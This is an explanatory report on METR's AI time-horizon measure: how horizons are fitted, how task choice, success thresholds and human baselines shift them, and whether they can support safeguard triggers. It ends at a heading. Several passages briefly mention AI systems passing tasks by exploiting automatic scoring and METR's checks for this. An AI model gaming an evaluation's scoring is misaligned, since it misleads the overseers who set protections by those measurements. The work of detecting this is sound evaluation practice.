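# How AI time-horizon figures depend on tasks, success rates and human baselines, and whether a safeguard trigger can rest on them

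## What a time horizon is and how it is calculated

A time horizon measures how capable an AI system is by how long people take to complete the tasks on which it should succeed at a stated rate. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The best-known figures come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research group, and mostly concern software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues), which credits the idea of rating AI by human working time to the researcher Richard Ngo, who proposed it in 2023.

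In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then a new Anthropic model. Within two weeks, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, declined to take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but still concluded from the underlying results that earlier forecasts had been too low. METR's test included 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

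A safeguard trigger is a rule that requires added protections once a measured or judged capability reaches a set point. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to choosing protections based on measured capabilities. A number in hours is attractive for such a rule because people outside the field can picture a day's work, and they get some warning before a steadily growing number reaches the set point.

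### From timed attempts to a curve

To calculate a time horizon, METR first measures how long tasks take people. It pays baseliners, skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, to make timed attempts. It keeps the successful attempts and combines their times with a geometric mean, which means multiplying the times together and taking the square root for two attempts, the cube root for three, and so on. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the human time for the task is two hours (the ordinary average would be two and a half). A very slow attempt raises the geometric mean less than it would raise an ordinary average, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts AI success better.

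Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data as outside statisticians. Their data cover the 228 tasks of TH1.1, the task suite (the fixed set of tasks from which METR calculates horizons) that METR introduced in January 2026. They report that a task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's value instead.

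METR then tests the AI system, which consists of a language model and a scaffold. The scaffold is software that lets the model run commands, edit files and see the results. METR gives the system the same instructions as the baseliners and runs it on each task about six to eight times, because it may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. A program scores each attempt. Some tasks produce a graded score instead of a pass or fail, and for these METR sets a pass mark meant to represent human performance. Testing one system takes roughly a thousand attempts and at least a week or two of calendar time, including time spent checking for passes the system got by exploiting the scoring.

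For each task, METR now has the human time and the share of the AI system's attempts that passed. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues found that the decline is roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time (R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On a logarithmic scale, each doubling covers the same distance, so the step from 15 to 30 minutes is as large as the step from 4 to 8 hours.

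METR then fits a curve to these points, separately for each AI system. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the predicted probability that the AI system passes a task.
- t is the human time of that task.
- h is the system's 50% horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer.
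- log is the natural logarithm.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When a task's human time t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 1/2, which is why h is the 50% horizon. The formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which is easier to use by hand and shows that p depends on t and h only through their ratio.

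Take an invented AI system with h = 2 hours and β = 1:

| Human time of the task (t) | t/h | log h − log t | Predicted success (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1/4 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 4 | −1.39 | 20% |

At this slope, each doubling of the task's length halves the odds of success. The odds are 4 to 1 at 30 minutes, 1 to 1 at 2 hours and 1 to 4 at 8 hours. The curve never reaches zero or one, so the system should still pass about 6% of attempts at 32-hour tasks and fail about 6% of attempts at 7.5-minute tasks. The curve also gives horizons for other success rates, and this system's 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

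METR knows which attempts passed and which failed, and has to find h and β from them. A computer searches for the pair of values that would make the observed results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose it tries h = 2 hours and β = 1, but the AI system passed most of its attempts at several eight-hour tasks. With those values, the formula gives only a 20% chance of success on tasks of that length, so the pair fits badly and the computer tries a longer horizon.

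The tasks in TH1.1 belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, with one to 20 tasks in each family. A system that can do one puzzle can probably do the next, so a large family adds less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

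The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. Ordinary item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on the time people need to complete it, which Nguyen and Fithian regard as the key idea of the approach. This lets METR express the result in hours, but it requires the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. METR counts the looseness of that relationship among its biggest sources of uncertainty, alongside the choice of tasks.

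The probability p is an average over tasks, so a system's success rate on a particular task can be far from p. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such a system a two-hour task may therefore well have chosen one that it always completes or always fails, rather than one on which it has an even chance.

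### What the 95% interval covers

A different team that wrote 228 tasks of the same general kind would have arrived at a different horizon for the same AI system. METR estimates how different with a hierarchical bootstrap, which makes many imitation data sets out of the real one:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, as many as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families turn up twice or more and others drop out.
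2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw the AI system's attempts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the weights, fit the curve again and record the new horizon.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the drawing 10,000 times to calculate their error bars. The 95% interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded values. The three levels matter because attempts at one task resemble each other, and so do tasks in one family. Drawing every attempt separately would count eight attempts at one task as eight independent pieces of evidence, which would make the interval too narrow.

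The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. Its lower end is a factor of 2.3 below the estimate of 12 hours, and its upper end is a factor of 5.5 above, because the suite has too few hard tasks. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours and not many longer than eight, and Opus 4.6 could do most of those at least sometimes. When a random draw omits several of the long tasks that it failed, little remains to pull the curve down at long task lengths, and the fitted horizon rises sharply. The upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task that Opus 4.6 attempted.

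Including more long tasks helps narrow the interval around the estimate. In its January announcement of TH1.1, METR (2026) reported that the new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous suite. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The interval leaves out several sources of uncertainty. The bootstrap treats each human time as exact, even where it rests on one baseliner or on an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, let the human times vary within their own uncertainty and found that the intervals widened by 14%, which is small relative to their original width. But this test covers errors that differ from task to task and so partly cancel out. If METR's human times were all too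 long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor too, and resampling would not reveal the error.

The interval also doesn't account for mistakes in the method. While METR's software had its fault, every bootstrap draw repeated it, so the interval didn't reflect the error, whose correction later lowered the figure from 14.5 to 12 hours. Nor does the interval allow for a different shape of curve. And because the bootstrap draws only from tasks METR already has, the interval describes uncertainty about that kind of work, not how well the same system would do at, say, running a negotiation.

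METR explains that the interval reflects the chance of getting the same estimate with an entirely new set of tasks. If METR ran the same system on the same tasks again, the figure should change less than the interval suggests.

### Hours of human work, not hours of running time

The hours in a time horizon are the times people need to complete tasks, used as a scale of difficulty. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the AI system can work unattended for 12 hours, as many people assume. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the calculation ignores the AI system's own running time. Two systems that pass the same tasks get the same horizon even if one takes ten times as long.

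The time an agent spends on a task can also differ a good deal from the time a person would need. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. An agent might finish a 12-hour task in a fraction of that time. It might also run for days without having a long horizon. METR's example is a series of 1,000 mathematics problems that each take a person one hour. Working through them all counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are unrelated and could be shared out among 1,000 people. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide in this way, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

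Cotra doubts whether this notion of a long task still applies as horizons grow. An hour of debugging is hard to split usefully among several people, but a month-long software project divides fairly well into parts, and teams often finish it faster that way. If most very long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a system with a horizon of perhaps 80 hours could make progress on projects of almost any size, and longer horizons would add little information. Cotra thinks projects probably can't be divided this completely, since breaking one down so cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

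The success rate is another reason not to treat the horizon as the length of time a system can work unattended. By definition, a system fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so an employer who left it alone with them would have to find and redo the failures. The human times also come from people who are new to the material, whom METR compares to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the project well would often need less time.

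Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review's view that people often misread METR's original chart because its measures are complex.

### The published figures from March 2025 to November 2026

METR's chart plots each AI system's horizon against its release date. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives the doubling time, which is how long the best systems' horizon takes to double. The calculation of each horizon does not use release dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into the chart.

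The first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. In March 2025 the highest horizon on it was about one hour, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. On the January 2026 suite, TH1.1, the doubling time was shorter for systems released since 2023, at 131 days. By 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the suite was close to saturation because the best systems failed too few of its tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

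The current figures date from 20 November 2026 and are based on a new suite, TH2, with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

| Date | Task suite | Highest 50% horizon of a public model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 (170 tasks) | about 1 hour | about 7 months (models since 2019) |
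| January 2026 | TH1.1 (228 tasks) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.3 months (models since 2023) |
| November 2026 | TH2 (new, harder tasks) | 27 hours | 3.6 months |

These rows do not fit neatly on one line. Nine months passed between the first figure for Opus 4.6 and the November update, which is two and a half doublings at the current pace. Starting from 12 hours, that would give a horizon of about 68 hours, far above the 27 that METR measured. Starting from 5.3 hours, the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, it would give 30. The February estimate may have been too high, which is consistent with its interval. But the tasks also changed in between, and horizons measured on different sets of tasks need not match.

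## Which tasks are in the test

In January 2026, METR revised its task suite, TH1, and measured 14 AI systems on the new version, TH1.1. The revision is a natural experiment, because the tasks changed while the systems stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and altered 53. It removed or altered tasks mainly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an AI system could easily pass by exploiting the scoring. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from TH1.

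The tasks come from three collections. HCAST supplies 157 of the 228, including all 73 additions. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies five research problems in machine learning, each meant to take an expert about eight hours. The other 66 make up SWAA, a set of single steps that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

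### The same systems on a revised suite

These are the 50% horizons, in minutes, of seven systems that METR measured on both suites:

| AI system | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
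| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between TH1 and TH1.1, GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half, the November 2023 GPT-4's fell by more than half, and Opus 4.5's changed by only about a tenth. No single factor therefore converts a TH1 figure into a TH1.1 figure. Time horizons fell for the two oldest systems and rose for the newer ones, which shortened the measured doubling time.

METR found that the new estimates generally lie within the 95% intervals of the old ones. An exception is the GPT-4 of November 2023, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. But staying within the old intervals is a weak test, because they allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the 170 old tasks in some form.

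METR changed its testing software at the same time. It moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much this mattered, METR ran several systems with both programs. The results for OpenAI's o3, again in minutes, separate the two changes:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 tasks | 94 | 78 |
| TH1.1 tasks | 116 | 119 |

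The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes under one program and 41 under the other. Changing the program made a difference of three minutes on the new tasks and 16 on the old ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 gives even cleaner evidence of the tasks' effect, because METR tested it with Vivaria both times and its horizon still fell by 35%.

The software did have some effect. On the TH1 tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and GPT-4o's horizon dropped from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes when METR switched to Inspect. METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes and that most of the rest came from the tasks and from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same TH1 tasks, although METR found no significant difference between its scores under the two programs. A gap of a third between two published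 horizons may therefore be due to chance.

### The scarcity of long tasks

During 2025, the best systems had horizons of one to four hours. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay, TH1 contained only 14 tasks of that length. If all 14 counted equally, each would account for about seven percentage points of the success rate in that range, so a system that learned to do two more of them would look much more capable.

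The essay's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and none of its attempts at tasks of two to four hours. METR's curve put its horizon at 59 minutes, because the failures on the longer tasks pulled the curve down. But there were only about six of those longer tasks, and most came from cybersecurity contests. The essay speculates that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons. Even if that is wrong, the same system might have had a longer horizon if METR had filled this range with ordinary programming problems.

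A developer could also raise its horizon by training on the subjects the tasks cover. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but the paper that introduced HCAST describes what each one is about, and many of the tasks in this range involve cybersecurity contests or machine learning. The essay argues that developers already concentrate on these subjects for commercial reasons, so the suite measures AI systems in the areas where they improve fastest. It does not accuse any developer of training for METR's chart.

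Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original paper, accepts part of this criticism in a later post for METR. Developers train their systems extensively on tasks that a program can score automatically. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would have to write more realistic tasks than the developers use in training, which is hard. Kwa adds that METR mostly writes tasks that current systems can't do but might manage within one or two years. METR tries to make these tasks equally fair to people and AI systems, but choosing them this way could still introduce a bias.

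TH1.1 has more long tasks than TH1, though METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 still depended heavily on 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. When METR recalculated the horizons without them in its March 2026 note, the model's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most systems, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5 to 10%, and sometimes it rose.

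METR traced nearly all of the drop to RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.5 had failed many of its attempts at four of them, and Opus 4.6 passed almost every time:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model to work as a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Get an older model to solve contest problems in the language Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict good settings for a large training run from small runs | 25% | 86% |
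| Repair a language model whose word representations are scrambled | 50% | 100% |

METR thinks the scores are legitimate and reflect Opus 4.6's particular strength at optimisation problems, in which the aim is to make a program faster or a model more accurate. If so, neither figure is wrong, and they differ because the suite with RE-Bench contains more long optimisation problems than the suite without it. Opus 4.6 could instead have seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

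Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the publication Transformer, suspects a wider problem with public tasks. TH1 contained 46 families of HCAST tasks, and Witkin identified 35 of them. The tasks have public solutions in eleven of those families and are public without their solutions in another ten. Systems trained on the solutions would get longer time horizons than their abilities justify.

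METR's calculation using only private tasks is evidence that memorised answers don't generally explain the results. If they did, removing the public tasks should have lowered most systems' horizons substantially, and it didn't. This evidence is not conclusive, because METR counts only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks as public, a much smaller share than Witkin estimates, so the calculation probably still included some of the tasks Witkin distrusts.

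METR's task weights matter much less than which tasks it includes. When METR gave tasks from large families as much weight as other tasks, the horizons changed by less than 10%. Removing all 66 SWAA tasks also changed them by less than 10%, because those tasks take only seconds and today's systems almost always pass them. The result depends mostly on the long tasks that systems sometimes fail, and METR has the fewest of these.

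### Mathematics, computer use and other software tests

All these changes stayed within software and related technical work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compared METR's suite with nine existing tests in other fields. METR mostly used scores published by others and its own estimates of how long the questions take people. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the same slope as on its own tasks, then found the horizon that would produce that score.

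The best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming, similar to their roughly 100 minutes on METR's suite. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about one to two and a half minutes, for visual computer use, in which a system operates websites and desktop programs much as a person would. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, so a system could plan the work correctly and still fail.

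The human times behind these comparisons are rough. For one mathematics test, Kwa personally timed 28 attempts. For competitive programming, METR used a rule of thumb of 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. METR is particularly unsure about OSWorld, which has no published breakdown from which to estimate a slope. But only a very large error could create a 40-fold gap. The figures describe systems from early 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

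The range widens further outside office work. In the later post for METR, Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Chess programs are at the other end, with horizons that may reach years.

Some tasks have no useful horizon. In tests of video understanding, METR used each video's length as the task length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the decline continued at that rate, its success would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR does not treat this as a 1,000-minute horizon. A question about a long video does not necessarily take more steps to answer than a question about a short one, so video length is a poor measure of difficulty.

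Something similar happens within programming. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance software jobs with known prices, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 showed no significant relationship with price. Jobs that pay more should usually take an engineer longer, so o1 should have done worse on them. METR found the result surprising because the skills involved seem close to those in its own suite, and Kwa later wrote that the reason was still unknown. Price may be a poor guide to working time. Or the jobs that take people longest may not be the hardest for AI systems, in which case a horizon would mean little for this kind of work.

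Another software test, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real bugs from open-source projects. Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from it for six systems and compared them with the horizons on METR's tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified (51 minutes) than on METR's tasks (39 minutes). Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the mismatch to the human times. SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long engineers who already know the code would take, and these seem to be far too short for the easiest bugs.

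The same difficulty affects *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which reports results for 17 unusual machine learning problems. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 38 hours on them, roughly three times METR's figure for the same model. But nobody timed people on these problems. Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. WeirdML's creator also estimated times for three of the problems, and these were three to eight times lower. Adjusting the models' estimates to match lowered the horizons by about the same factor and brought them close to METR's, though the creator thinks this is probably a coincidence. The original gap may therefore come from the estimates of human time rather than from the tasks.

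WeirdML also gives evidence that human time doesn't fully capture how difficult a task is for AI systems. Each problem has several target scores, from 25% to 95%, and each target has its own estimated human time. If human time captured difficulty for AI systems, easy and hard targets should give the same horizon, but for GPT-5 the hard targets gave shorter ones. WeirdML's creator suggests that some problems mainly require a lot of routine code, which AI systems write easily, while others need one good idea. Two problems that take a person equally long could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system.

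### Tasks from across the labour market

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. One language model picked out tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the working time, and another wrote short, concrete examples of each. The results cover 6,648 tasks, 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and more than 60,000 ratings by people with experience in the occupation. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

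The success rate hardly depended on task length. Across all models it was 60%, and it fell by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. Each doubling of length reduced the odds of success by about 8%, compared with about 45% at the average slope that METR used for its own suite in July 2025.

Because the curve is so flat, the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Mertens and colleagues found that the 80% horizon of the best systems never exceeded about five minutes in the period they studied. For a leading system released in mid-2025, their fitted equation implies an 80% horizon of about two minutes and a 50% horizon of about 1,000 hours, which is far longer than nearly all the tasks in the survey. Neither number is a good summary of a system that succeeds about 70% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success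 rates at fixed task lengths.

In its July 2025 study, METR left a test out of its main analysis if, for most systems, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The factor in the labour-market survey is about 1.08, so under METR's rule these tasks would have no meaningful time horizon.

Mertens and colleagues considered several reasons for the difference from METR's results. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds, which AI systems nearly always pass, but METR's curve stayed steep when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from the data. The workers' estimates of task length are imprecise, and such errors flatten a curve. But a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap, which they consider implausible. They think it more likely that the tasks themselves differ. METR's tasks tend to have one correct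 result, such as a repaired fault, while much ordinary work can be done acceptably in many ways.

Subject matter seems to explain only a small part of this, since the curve for computer and mathematical occupations was about as flat as the curve for the whole survey. The form of the tasks probably matters more. Every example had to fit into about 150 words and contain all the information needed, and the models could write at most 700 words in reply. They did not have to open files, run programs or recover from their own mistakes. A rater can also tell more easily that a short answer to a long assignment reads well than whether it would work in practice. A programmer's task in this survey is therefore a different kind of test from one in HCAST, even if both would take a person five hours.

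### How messy the tasks are

Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which METR's tasks are easier than much real work. A program scores the result, so each task needs a clearly defined goal. The system doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to ration a limited resource. A single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the system changes it. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work.

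To measure the effect, two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work "messy". A task earns a point for each feature it has, such as no way to check the answer, irreversible mistakes, or an opponent who exploits weak play. Tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

AI systems did worse on messier tasks even after Kwa and colleagues allowed for task length. Each extra messiness point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. If that held for more complex work, the success rate on a task with eight points would be almost 40 percentage points lower than on an average task of the same length. But it would be unwise to extend this trend very far, because messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for length, and METR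 chose the 16 messiness features partly because it expected AI systems of the time to struggle with them.

A small experiment by METR showed how hard it is to predict what will make a task difficult for an AI system. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the hint about which report contained the answer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the document had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely. This result runs against the assumption behind time horizons that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI systems.

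Witkin argues that METR should have headlined its results on messy tasks. When Kwa and colleagues divided their tasks into a messier and a less messy half, no system passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin considers these tasks the closest to real software work, and so thinks METR's chart shows performance on the wrong tasks. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

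Kwa and colleagues at METR answered this kind of objection in the original paper. They found that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign that progress on the messier half had slowed or stopped. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

This concerns how fast horizons grow, whereas Witkin's complaint is mainly about how long they are. Systems can improve just as fast on messy tasks and still have a much shorter horizon on them. Witkin's low figure of 30% success is also partly due to task length, because the messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer. Even the messiest tasks score only 8 out of 16 for messiness, so neither the messier nor the less messy half provides much evidence about work such as managing a project with several people.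 METR later found that success drops when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying only on automatic tests, which is consistent with Witkin's criticism.

### Why there is no single true horizon

A simple calculation shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. Suppose an AI system has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes on software tasks and 4 minutes on visual computer use, a ratio of 60, which is within the range METR found in July 2025. Suppose also that β = 1 for both kinds of task, so the chance of success on a task of t minutes is 240/(240 + t) for software and 4/(4 + t) for computer use.

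In the first suite, 90% of the tasks at every length are software and 10% are computer use. The pooled 50% horizon is the length at which the combined success rate equals one half:

0.9 × 240/(240 + t) + 0.1 × 4/(4 + t) = 0.5

The solution is about 194 minutes, or 3 hours 14 minutes. In the second suite, half of the tasks are software and half are computer use:

0.5 × 240/(240 + t) + 0.5 × 4/(4 + t) = 0.5

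This simplifies to t² = 240 × 4 = 960, so t is about 31 minutes. The horizon has fallen by a factor of six, although the system is as capable as before.

| | 31-minute tasks | 194-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software | 89% | 55% |
| Success on computer use | 11% | 2% |
| Combined success, 90% software | 81% | 50% |
| Combined success, 50% software | 50% | 29% |

METR would fit one S-shaped curve to all the results, which would give a somewhat different number for the first suite but wouldn't fix the problem. In the second suite, the system has a 50% horizon of 31 minutes. At that length, it passes nearly nine in ten software tasks but about one in nine computer-use tasks. Someone who knew only the pooled figure would underestimate the system on software tasks and overestimate it on computer-use tasks.

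We can't say which of the two mixes is correct until someone decides what the horizon is supposed to describe. A pollster estimating support for a party can draw names from the electoral roll. Everyone agrees on who belongs to the population, so a larger sample brings the estimate closer to the true figure. No comparable list exists of all the tasks that people might give to an AI system. O*NET comes closest for paid work, but it doesn't settle how much each task should count. An economist might weight tasks by the hours people spend on them, while someone worried about cyberattacks would care mostly about the steps of an attack.

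METR ran into this problem when it revised its suite. It had no strict criteria for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones. METR therefore says the revision slightly changed what it was estimating. On this account, the two figures for GPT-5, 138 minutes and 214 minutes, are estimates of slightly different things. More tasks of the same kind would make either estimate more precise, but wouldn't show which is GPT-5's true horizon.

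The missing definition is a bigger problem for longer horizons. In the post for METR, Kwa gives the example of an AI system with a three-year horizon. This could mean that the system can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project alone. The suite Kwa was discussing offers no way to decide between the two meanings, because all of its tasks are self-contained and none involves interaction with a person.

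## What counts as success, and how often

Even on a fixed set of tasks, a time horizon depends on two choices METR makes about success. The first is the pass mark, which is how good an attempt must be to count as a success. The second is the success rate, and the horizon is the task length at which the AI's attempts pass at that rate. A two-hour horizon could therefore mean that the AI does rough work on two-hour tasks half the time, or that it does polished work on them nearly every time.

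### The 80% horizon

METR publishes horizons at success rates of 50% and 80% and reads both off the same fitted curve, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is a task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

1 + (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 = 1.25

(t/h)^β = 1/4

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and a slope (β) close to 1, so its 80% horizon was about a quarter as long, or 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon was about a tenth as long ((1/4)^(1/β) ≈ 0.1), or roughly 1 hour 10 minutes.

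The table adds two systems. Their figures come from METR's report on GPT-5, as collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The slopes are calculated from the two horizons.

| AI system | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.8 |
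| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 | 0.6 |

A smaller slope means success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. At a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, while at 0.6 it reduces them by about a third. With a smaller slope, tasks must be shortened more to raise success from 50% to 80%, so the two horizons are further apart. If Opus 4.6 had the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1, its 80% horizon would be three hours.

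Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons for the systems in the original paper. That ratio would put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at two hours or more, nearly twice the published figure. The choice of success rate also affects the amount of apparent progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold.

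### Why the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement

METR takes the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon rather than estimating it separately. In a January 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa explains that the parameters h and β determine the whole curve, so results on long tasks affect the fit on short ones, and vice versa. A system that gets better at long tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

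An invented example shows how. Suppose METR makes equally many attempts at tasks of three lengths, first with an old system and then with a new one that is better only at the longest tasks:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 2 hours | 3 hours 14 minutes |
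| Fitted 80% horizon | 30 minutes | 21 minutes |

The new system is at least as good at every task length, but its 80% horizon is almost a third shorter. No curve of METR's shape passes through all of the system's results. The fitted curve is flatter, which brings it closer to the 40% success rate on long tasks but makes it slightly too low on short ones.

This may have happened to Opus 4.6, whose strong results on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks would flatten the curve by raising its long end. The published 80% horizon could then be too short, and some alternative curves give a longer one. Kwa says the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought, meant to check that the trend did not depend on the choice of 50%.

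### Ord's half-life model

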